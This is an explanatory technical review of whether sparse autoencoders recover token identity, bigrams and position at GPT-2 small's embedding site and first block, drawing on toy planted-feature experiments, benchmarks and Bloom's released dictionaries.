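# Do sparse autoencoders recover token identity, bigrams and position in a transformer's first layers?

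## What is known in advance about a transformer's first layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide neural network trained on a language model's internal activity. It takes the list of numbers the model holds at some point in its computation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one thing a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a part of speech. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, which makes the method appealing but its results hard to judge, because there is no list of right answers for the middle of a large model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 of these dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models and noted that the field had no agreed measure of their quality.

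In the first layers of a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), unlike in deeper layers, anyone with the weights can work out what the activations contain. At first they contain the current piece of text and its position, and slightly later they also contain the piece before it. The features a sparse autoencoder finds can therefore be checked against a known answer. If it failed to find "this is the word Obama" where the activations contain almost nothing else, that would cast doubt on claims about subtler features in deeper layers. Success would be weaker evidence, because a method can succeed on easy structure and still fail on hard structure.

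### One sentence followed into GPT-2

GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily because it is small and open. Its tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. The sentence "We met Barack Obama" becomes the four tokens "We", " met", " Barack" and " Obama". The leading spaces are part of the tokens, so the tokenizer treats a word with a space before it and the same word without one as different strings. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token when it has a space before it but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Token identity is therefore close to word identity but not the same.

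Each vocabulary entry has its own row of 768 numbers in a table, the embedding matrix $W_E$. A second table, $W_{pos}$, has one row for each of the 1,024 positions that GPT-2 can handle. For token $v$ at position $t$, the model looks up both rows and adds them:

$$x_t = W_E[v] + W_{pos}[t]$$

For " Obama" at position 3, counting from zero, the result is the " Obama" row plus the row for position 3. The vector at this point, called the embedding site, contains nothing else, so " Obama" has the same 768 numbers after " Barack" as after " Michelle" if its position is the same. There are about 51 million possible vectors (50,257 times 1,024), each the sum of two rows from a set of only 51,281. That many rows cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so they overlap, and a dictionary has to separate them despite the overlap.

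The split into token and position is determined only up to a constant, because adding a fixed vector to every token row and subtracting it from every position row leaves every sum unchanged. This is harmless, since an SAE's bias term can absorb the constant. The token rows can also have structure of their own, which is a more serious complication. For example, the rows for surnames may share a component, and so may the rows for tokens that begin with a capital. So although "token plus position" fully describes how GPT-2 builds the vector, the vector could also be broken down further.

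Not every model adds position information to the token embeddings. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues add it only when computing attention weights, and the Llama and Gemma models use rotary embeddings, which also act inside attention. In such models the embedding site holds only the token, so there are no position latents to find there.

From here on the 768 numbers act as a running total, the residual stream, to which each later part of the model adds its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of a transformer as two additions, the first by attention and the second by a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

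$$x^{mid}_t = x_t + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_t;\, x_{1:t}) \qquad\qquad x^{out}_t = x^{mid}_t + \text{MLP}(x^{mid}_t)$$

GPT-2 small has twelve such blocks. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another, and it does so through several heads that work side by side. A head multiplies the vector at every position by a matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average of the results over the current and earlier positions, multiplies that average by $W_O$ and adds it to the stream. Suppose that one head in the first block puts nearly all its weight on the position just before. The stream at " Obama" then becomes roughly

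$$W_E[\text{Obama}] + W_{pos}[3] + W_O W_V\,(W_E[\text{Barack}] + W_{pos}[2])$$

plus whatever the other heads contribute. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each sublayer.) Heads of this kind do occur. In a one-layer model Elhage and colleagues found one that attends either to the present token or to the previous one, and they explain how position embeddings make it possible: if the embeddings follow sine waves, a step of one place amounts to a rotation, and the weights that match positions against each other can apply that same rotation. Still, the architecture only permits the previous token to appear in the stream. Whether a given model's first block really puts it there, and how strongly, depends on the trained weights.

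An attention head copies information that depends only on the source token, and the current token affects only how much of it is copied. After attention, the residual stream therefore holds "the current token is Obama" and "the previous token was Barack" as two parts of a sum. A separate direction for the pair requires a non-linear step, and the MLP is the first strongly non-linear component. It processes each position separately, expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. This sum is the first-block output.

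Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the Pythia models depart from this order. Their attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP receives the stream as it was before attention. Since Pythia also uses rotary embeddings, its first MLP receives only the current token, and a researcher can list all its possible inputs by going through the vocabulary once.

### Input bigrams and output bigram statistics

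A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, but the literature on first layers uses the word in two ways. An input bigram is the previous token and the current one, so at " Obama" in the example it is (" Barack", " Obama"). An output bigram statistic is the probability of the next token given only the current one. At " Barack", the model should give " Obama" a high probability.

Output bigram statistics need no attention at all, as Elhage and colleagues show with a transformer that has no layers. Such a model looks up the token's embedding and multiplies it straight away by a second matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which gives every vocabulary entry a score for coming next. The whole model is one product of two matrices:

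$$T = W_U W_E$$

The entry of $T$ for the pair ($v$, $w$) is the score of $w$ as the successor of $v$. The model's only input is $v$, so its best prediction for $w$ is the frequency with which $w$ follows $v$ in the training text. Training therefore pushes $T$ towards the logarithm of that conditional probability, up to a constant for each $v$ that cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities. $T$ can only approximate these values, because the full table would have about 2.5 billion entries with GPT-2's vocabulary and the model would have to represent it using 768 dimensions.

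The same product appears in every larger transformer, where it describes the direct path an embedding takes along the residual stream to the output, without passing through any layer. Other parts of a larger model predict many of the same statistics, and the direct path accounts for the rest. Elhage and colleagues give the example used here, that "Barack" often comes before "Obama", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

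A latent that fires on " Barack" and raises the probability of " Obama" detects a single token rather than a pair, so it can exist at the embedding site. A latent that fires on " Obama" only when " Barack" came before it needs information about an earlier token, which is not yet available at that site. Tokens with similar successors also have a reason to have similar embeddings, so a latent that fires on many first names may well reflect something the model has learned, even though the answer key lists those names separately.

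### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) brought the SAE to wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Single neurons had proved poor units of analysis. One neuron in this model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are present at once.

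An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Lieberum and colleagues call each learned unit a latent and reserve "feature" for the structure the model is supposed to contain. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which obscures the question of whether the latents recover that structure. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction, row $i$ of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it fires and how strongly. It also has a decoder direction, column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Because the two directions need not agree, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an encoder view of a latent, based on the inputs that activate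 it, from a decoder view, based on the geometry of the directions.

In its original form the SAE has a training loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activations, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that without this penalty the network could rebuild its inputs without disentangling anything. The loss has no term for whether a latent has a meaning or for what the model later does with the activation.

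The function $\sigma$ is what mostly differs between published dictionaries:

- ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, one for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that the L1 penalty shrinks every positive activation towards zero, even those of latents that should fire. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it fixes the number of active latents at $k$ for every token, easy or hard. The JumpReLU dictionaries of *Gemma Scope* let that number vary between tokens, and are trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations.

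A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. Dunefsky and colleagues feed it the input of an MLP sublayer and train it to predict that sublayer's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder approximates an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's encoder directions are in the MLP's input space, and its decoder directions are in the output space. In the first block, a researcher can therefore compare the encoder directions with token embeddings, but has no reason to expect the decoder directions to resemble them.

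Nearly every paper on the subject uses four more terms. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A dead latent is one that never fires on the data used to check it; Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Feature splitting occurs when one feature divides into several narrower latents as the dictionary grows, as when "math" gives way to "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term feature absorption, which occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there.

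Dead latents need to be defined carefully in the first layers. A latent that correctly fires on only one very rare token may go 10 million tokens without firing, so a check on ordinary text could count it as dead.

### What "layer 0" refers to

The label "layer 0" can refer to different places in published dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries latent by latent, lists *0-RES-JB*, a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 latents, under "Layer 0". Its page gives the exact location as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, which is the stream before the first block (the embedding site). In *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, from the same developer, Joseph Bloom, the example for block 0 uses `blocks.0.hook_resid_post`, which is the stream after the first block.

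*Gemma Scope* also counts from zero, with layer 0 as the first block after the embedding. Its residual-stream dictionaries sit after the MLP, so the one for layer 0 describes the first block's output. *Llama Scope*, by He and colleagues, labels its 256 dictionaries by layer and site, with R for the residual stream after the MLP, A for the attention output, M for the MLP output and TC for a transcoder. Its layer-0 residual dictionary also describes the first block's output, and the "L0" at the start of its label means layer 0, not the L0 measure of sparsity. The SAE library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has the clearest names, with separate hook points for the embedding (`embed_tokens`) and the first block (`layers.0`). New releases keep appearing, including Google's *Gemma Scope 2* for the Gemma 3 models, which has SAEs at three sites as well as transcoders, so it is worth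 checking what layer 0 refers to in each one.

The meaning of a result from a "layer 0" dictionary depends on which activations the dictionary was trained on. At GPT-2's embedding site, it is close to inevitable that most latents respond to single tokens, because the activations contain only token and position information. At the first-block output, attention could have mixed in earlier tokens and the MLP could have combined them, so the same result would be informative about the model or the dictionary.

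### Four meanings of "recover"

Whether a dictionary recovers a known feature depends on what counts as recovery, and papers in this area use at least four standards.

By one standard, a sparse autoencoder recovers a feature if one of its decoder directions matches the feature's direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so even a mediocre match is far above chance.

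Another test is whether the latent is active on all the inputs that contain the feature (full recall) and on no others (full precision). People who browse a latent's strongest examples easily overlook recall. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring barely penalized it for the other occurrences of "stop", where the unit did not fire. This is the same mistake as taking an input-bigram latent for a token latent.

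One can also require a one-to-one correspondence, with a single latent for the feature. A further possible requirement is that the latent have the same causal effect as the feature, so that setting the latent to zero changes the model's output as removing the feature would. Bricken and colleagues want a latent's downstream effects to agree with the account of when it fires.

These standards come apart even in a tiny case. Imagine a language with two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and two positions, first and second. Give the tokens the directions $c$ and $d$ and the positions $p$ and $q$, all of length one and at right angles to one another. There are four possible embeddings, $c+p$, $c+q$, $d+p$ and $d+q$, and all are equally common. Here are four dictionaries for them:

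- *Separate* has one latent each for $c$, $d$, $p$ and $q$.
- *Paired* has one latent for each complete embedding, such as $c+p$.
- *Split* is like *Separate*, except that "cat" has two latents with the same decoder direction $c$. One fires in the first position and the other in the second.
- *Shifted* stores $d+p$ in its bias. One latent adds $c-d$ when the token is "cat", and another adds $q-p$ when the position is second.

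All four rebuild every embedding without error, and none of their "cat" latents ever fires on "dog". On everything else they differ:

| Dictionary | L0 | Cosine of a "cat" latent with $c$ | "Cat" inputs on which it fires | Latents for "cat" | Effect of setting it to zero where it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 1.00 | all | 1 | removes "cat", keeps position |
| Paired | 1 | 0.71 | half | 2 | removes "cat" and position |
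| Split | 2 | 1.00 | half | 2 | removes "cat", keeps position |
| Shifted | 1 | 0.71 | all | 1 | turns "cat" into "dog" |

*Split* has the right direction but misses half the cases. *Shifted* fires in exactly the right cases, but its direction and effect are wrong. Only *Separate* meets all four standards, and minimising the training loss does not favour it. *Paired* and *Shifted* use one active latent on average, while *Separate* uses two. With decoder directions of length one, the L1 penalty per token is 1.41 for *Paired* and *Shifted* and 2 for *Separate*. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme form of this problem, in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by packing the space with latents, yet reveal no structure.

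Such solutions are less feasible in real dictionaries. *Paired* would need about 51 million latents to cover GPT-2's embeddings, and a bias can replace only one of the 50,257 tokens, or an average of them. But a dictionary can still use single latents for its most common combinations, and this is more likely when features always occur together. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on synthetic features and found a latent whose decoder direction matched its feature perfectly, although the latent did not activate on some inputs containing that feature.

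All four standards also assume that someone has picked the right feature to look for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own test for known features "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". The assumption is safer in the first layers than elsewhere, because GPT-2 adds one embedding row per token, but it could still be wrong. A dictionary that builds " Obama" out of a surname latent, a politics latent and a capital-letter latent would fail any test for a single " Obama" latent, yet it might still describe the embedding correctly.

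## Experiments with planted features

Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder recovers features by training it on artificial data whose features they chose. They choose a set of directions, add a few of them together at random to make each artificial activation vector, and train the autoencoder on millions of these vectors. Because they know every direction and which features are present in each vector, they can check the autoencoder's results directly. The experiment doesn't need a language model, so it can only show how autoencoders behave on data of that design. A failure is still informative, because the data usually satisfy all the method's assumptions.

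### The 2022 experiment

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the company Conjecture, made artificial data from 512 planted features, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, so the directions could not all be orthogonal. Each vector contained five features on average, each at a random strength between 0 and 1, and some features were more common than others. They used the original type of sparse autoencoder, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and in most runs gave it one latent per feature.

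Their score for a dictionary was the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For every planted feature, one finds the latent whose decoder direction lies closest to it, and then averages these best cosines:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\,\max_j\,\cos(D_j, F_g)$$

Here $F_g$ is the direction of planted feature $g$, $G$ is the number of planted features, and $D_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score about 0.2 in this set-up, because the best of 512 is closer to a planted feature than a typical one is.

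The autoencoders recovered almost all the planted features when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that an autoencoder might reconstruct the vectors well from the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too small, giving low reconstruction error but poor recovery. Extra latents hurt recovery less, and dictionaries with up to eight latents per planted feature still recovered nearly all the features. The researchers also reported that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, but another group later traced this to the original code, which divided the penalty by the number of latents.

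The experiments revealed three signs of recovery that can be checked in a real model, where the true features are unknown. First, dead latents almost never appeared while the dictionary had no more latents than there were features, and began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Second, the loss was "sticky", meaning that the reconstruction error hardly changed over a range of penalties and then jumped. Recovery was good within that range. Third, dictionaries of different sizes agreed with one another when they were correct, since only one set of directions is correct and incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways.

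They then trained dictionaries on the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, and the signs looked different. No dead latents appeared, even with 102,400 latents. The loss had a flat region but no clear peak to mark the right dictionary size, and the MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. The researchers could not tell whether the dictionaries were still too small, the training data too limited or the activations too noisy. When the other group repeated the work on a still smaller transformer, the cosine similarities of individual latents fell into two clusters, one of nearly identical latents and one of latents no closer than random directions, so an average of 0.4 may describe hardly any individual latent.

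In a discussion of these results, the researchers were asked how many features to expect in the first layer. They guessed about as many as the vocabulary has entries, roughly 50,000. They added that the number could be higher, because the first MLP comes after attention and can respond to combinations of tokens, or lower, because a small network may compress many directions away.

### Too few active latents

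In the 2022 experiment, the L1 penalty influenced the number of active latents (L0) but did not set it directly. Many newer dictionaries fix L0 in advance. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when the chosen L0 differs from the number of features actually present. They mostly used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so L0 is fixed only on average and can be a fraction.

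Their smallest model has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40 percent of the time, so a vector contains two on average, and the first feature tends to appear together with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five exactly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The autoencoder moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when another was present, those four latents took on a negative component of it instead.

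A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 11, the trained dictionary matched the true features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was a mixture. Mixing reduced the error at an L0 of 5, where the true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88 and the trained one had 2.73. When only five latents can be active for about eleven features, a latent reconstructs more of the vector if it also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

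Raising L0 later in training did not fully undo the damage from starting too low. Dictionaries whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong features, while those whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 ended up with the correct ones.

At GPT-2's embedding site, the nominal L0 is two, with one feature for the token and one for the position. A dictionary with a higher L0 activates more latents than it needs, which according to these results is a milder error than activating too few. But if each token row is itself a combination of components, the true L0 is higher than two and its value is unknown.

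### Too few latents in the dictionary

A dictionary can also lack latents altogether. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the extreme case of a single latent and two features at right angles, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with $f_1$ present in a quarter of the samples. Ideally the latent would represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$. What it learned depended on how the two features occurred together:

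| Relation between the features | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $f_1$ only | not needed |
| $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$ | $f_1$ plus about a quarter as much $f_2$ | no |
| $f_2$ is more likely when $f_1$ is present | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | yes, if the correlation is weak |
| $f_2$ is less likely when $f_1$ is present | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | no |

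Even in the independent case, the bias still included the direction of $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, which is how often $f_2$ occurs.

The paper calls this mixing "hedging". If a latent points exactly along $f_1$, the reconstruction misses all of $f_2$ whenever both features are present. Tilting the latent slightly towards $f_2$ reduces the total squared error. When the dictionary had a latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned correlated and anti-correlated features correctly.

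The same thing happens in a real language model. Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to dictionaries trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, continued the training and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The movement was by far the largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above the random level at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

### Absorption in numbers

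When one feature implies another and the dictionary has a latent for each, absorption occurs instead of hedging. To see why, let $s$ be the direction of a parent feature, "starts with S", and $t$ the direction of a child feature, "the token is *short*", where $s$ and $t$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation on "short" is $s+t$. On other tokens that begin with S, it is $s$, ignoring their other features.

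One dictionary has a latent for $s$ and a latent for $t$. On "short" both fire with strength 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2. Another dictionary keeps the latent for $s$ but replaces the one for $t$ with a latent along the sum, $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$. On "short" this latent fires alone, with strength $\sqrt{2}$:

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}} = s+t$$

The reconstruction is again exact, but L0 is now 1 and the L1 penalty is about 1.41. The two dictionaries have the same loss on all other S-tokens. The second dictionary therefore has the lower training loss, although its "starts with S" latent does not activate on a word that starts with S.

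An ordinary ReLU encoder can do this. If the parent latent has the encoder direction $s-t$, the input to its ReLU is 1 when the activation is $s$ and 0 when it is $s+t$. The combined latent can have the encoder direction $\sqrt{2}\,t$, which gives 0 on $s$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $s+t$. The parent latent's decoder direction is still $s$. *Feature Hedging* uses this mismatch between encoder and decoder directions to distinguish absorption from hedging, which changes both directions in the same way.

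Absorption also benefits TopK dictionaries, even though they have no sparsity penalty. If one latent replaces two on "short", another of the $k$ active latents can be used to reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, because each additional latent can take over another child. If every token that begins with S has its own latent, the parent latent never has to fire. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, so changing the size trades one problem for the other. Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionaries inside one another to avoid absorption. For example, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few thousand, then all of them. General features tend to end up in the small inner dictionaries. But those dictionaries are narrow, and Chanin and colleagues found that they hedge more.

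In this example, the vector $s+t$ at the embedding site is the embedding row of "short". A latent along that row counts as recovery if the answer key lists tokens, but as absorption if the key lists first letters, because the latent then hides the parent. The choice of key therefore also affects how to interpret the first-letter tests on language models.

### Over-splitting and occlusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a related problem in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One relevant attribute, which of the two names comes first, has only two values. Dictionaries trained on activations from this task nevertheless devoted many more than two latents to it, most without a clear interpretation.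 Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. They also describe occlusion, in which the dictionary tends to learn only the larger of two relevant attributes, even when they differ only slightly in size. They reproduced both problems in simple toy models, so neither depends on the complexity of a real language model.

Absorption may be one cause of over-splitting, because it can lower the L1 penalty. Suppose that a binary feature $b$ always occurs with one of ten names, and that all the feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors. A dictionary with one latent for $b$ and one for each name has an L1 penalty of 2 on every input. A dictionary with ten latents, each along the sum of $b$ and one name, lowers the penalty to 1.41, but it spreads $b$ over all ten and has no latent for $b$ alone.

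At GPT-2's embedding site, over-splitting would look like the *Split* or *Paired* dictionary for "cat" and "dog". Occlusion would leave the token or the position without proper latents.

### Benchmarks with thousands of features

The toy models above isolate one cause at a time and are far smaller than any real dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined these causes on a larger scale in *SynthSAEBench*. Their standard data set has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds form trees, in which a child can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of several siblings can be present at a time. A vector contains 34 features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that dictionaries for real language models also have fewer latents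 than there are features.

Since every feature is known, each latent can be scored as a detector for its nearest feature using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Across five types of autoencoder and L0 values from 15 to 45, Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the same vectors with the correct labels, reached 0.974. The information was therefore linearly readable, but the autoencoders did not fully isolate it. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

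An autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well without recovering the planted features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the vectors best but were poor at finding the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders reconstructed even better, but their recovery got worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more crowded test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three types of dictionary explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance and recovered almost none of the features, although TopK succeeded in one version of the data.

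*SynthSAEBench* also complicates the counting of dead latents. At an L0 of 15, many latents in the Matryoshka dictionaries and some in the BatchTopK ones were counted as dead, but most of them did fire occasionally, just too rarely to show up in a check of that length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had got stuck in a poor solution. Such a count can't distinguish these latents from good latents for very rare tokens.

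### What the cosine score misses

The benchmark also measures how closely the latents' directions match the planted features, using a stricter variant of MMCS. It pairs latents with features so that none is used twice, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity and averages the absolute cosines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 dictionaries on the same data and found averages between 0.56 and 0.79. Random directions would get about 0.15, so the dictionaries had learned a good deal, but most of their directions still differed noticeably from the planted features.

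This score does not depend on when a latent fires. In the example with "short", the parent's best cosine is 1.00 and the child's is 0.71, which gives an MMCS of 0.85. The parent scores higher even though its latent fails to fire on "short", while the child's latent fires in exactly the right cases. Shuffling the encoder directions of a perfect dictionary, so that every latent fired on the wrong inputs, would still leave the score at 1.

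Chanin's 35 dictionaries show the same gap in practice. As L0 rose, the direction score held steady or improved slightly, but F1 fell throughout for four of the five SAE types. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 and then fell. The additional firings were increasingly false positives, which comparing decoder directions cannot detect.

Conversely, tests that use only the encoder can't detect faults in the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary from layer 12 and left its encoder unchanged. The score for predicting properties of a text from a few latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for automatically written explanations stayed at 0.790. But the score for editing one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

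### Why tokens are a hard case

None of the designs closely resembles a transformer's first layer. The table compares them with GPT-2 small's embedding site, where each token row and each position row counts as one feature. The latent count for GPT-2 small is 24,576, the size of the dictionary on Neuronpedia.

| Data | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Present at once | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
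| 2022 experiment | 512 | 256 | 2 | 5 | 512 in most runs |
| Larger wrong-L0 model | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 11 | 50 |
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 | 4,096 |
| Korznikov's test | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 3,200 |
| GPT-2 embedding site | 51,281 | 768 | 67 | 2 | 24,576 |

GPT-2's embeddings are more crowded than any of the artificial data, but only two features are present at a time, which makes the features easier to tell apart. A recovery rate from one of these experiments therefore may not hold for GPT-2.

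Real token frequencies make a dictionary's task harder than the table suggests. In ordinary text they roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. If this held exactly for GPT-2's vocabulary, the 24,576 most common tokens would make up about 94 percent of all text. A dictionary with one latent for each of these tokens could reconstruct the token part of nearly every activation, even with no latents for the other half of the vocabulary. *SynthSAEBench* is much easier in this respect, because even its rarest features occur about once in 2,000 samples. Under Zipf's law, only about 175 GPT-2 tokens would be that common.

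How the dictionary treats rare tokens depends on how similar their embeddings are. Consider the case where two equally frequent tokens share a single latent and their embeddings have length one and are at right angles. Pointing the latent at one token leaves a squared error of 0 on that token and 1 on the other, while pointing it halfway between them leaves 0.5 on each. The totals are equal, so if one token is even slightly more common, the latent points at that token and the dictionary misses the rarer one.

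If the rows instead have a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because both tokens are surnames, a latent along one row can also fire at half strength on the other token, which leaves a total error of 0.75. A latent halfway between them leaves an error of 0.25 on each, or 0.5 in total. Merging the two tokens is now the better solution unless the sparsity penalty is heavy. The merged latent would look like a surname latent, and we could not tell from its activations alone whether the model uses such a category or the dictionary had too few latents.

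Only one token can occupy a given position, so tokens are also negatively correlated, the case in which a stronger penalty did not reduce hedging. For most of the vocabulary, though, the effect should be tiny. Two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of text have a correlation of about −0.00001, so exclusion alone should cause almost no mixing between their latents. For rare tokens, the shortage of latents and the similarity of the embeddings should matter far more.

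## Passing every token and position through a dictionary of GPT-2's embeddings

At GPT-2 small's embedding site, researchers can check a dictionary in a real model the way they would on artificial data. Every activation there is the sum of one token embedding and one position embedding, so they can build every possible input and record how the dictionary responds. For texts of up to 128 tokens, there are 50,257 × 128 possible inputs, or about 6.4 million. Testing all of them checks rare tokens as thoroughly as common ones, which no sample of ordinary text can do.

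### Bloom's dictionaries

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 dictionaries, each a ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty. He trained each one on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in 128-token pieces. Each dictionary is trained on the residual stream before a block, so layer 0 refers to the embeddings and layer 1 to the first block's output.

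| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Latents alive | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 100% | 3.45 |
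| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

The last column is GPT-2's average next-token loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Without replacement, the loss is 3.3. The reconstruction therefore raises the loss very little at the embedding site, though the exact difference is uncertain because Bloom gives the original loss to only one decimal place.

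Another researcher soon re-evaluated layers 1 and 7 and noticed that Bloom's code did not subtract the mean activation before calculating the variance, which inflates the share of variance explained. Bloom repeated the calculation for those two layers and got nearly the same figures, but he did not report a corrected figure for the embedding site.

### Fewer latents than tokens

If 80 percent of the latents are alive, the dictionary has about 19,700 live latents for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at least 30,600 tokens can't have a latent of their own. The dictionary must represent them with combinations of latents, represent them the same way as similar tokens, or reconstruct them badly.

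The high share of variance explained suggests that reconstruction is usually not bad. Under Zipf's law, a dictionary with one latent for each of the 19,700 most common tokens and none for the rest would miss the token part of about 8 percent of activations. Bloom's dictionary leaves less than 1 percent of the variance unexplained, and the figure would still be below 2 percent if the missing correction for the mean doubled it. This comparison is rough, because rare tokens may be even rarer than Zipf's law predicts.

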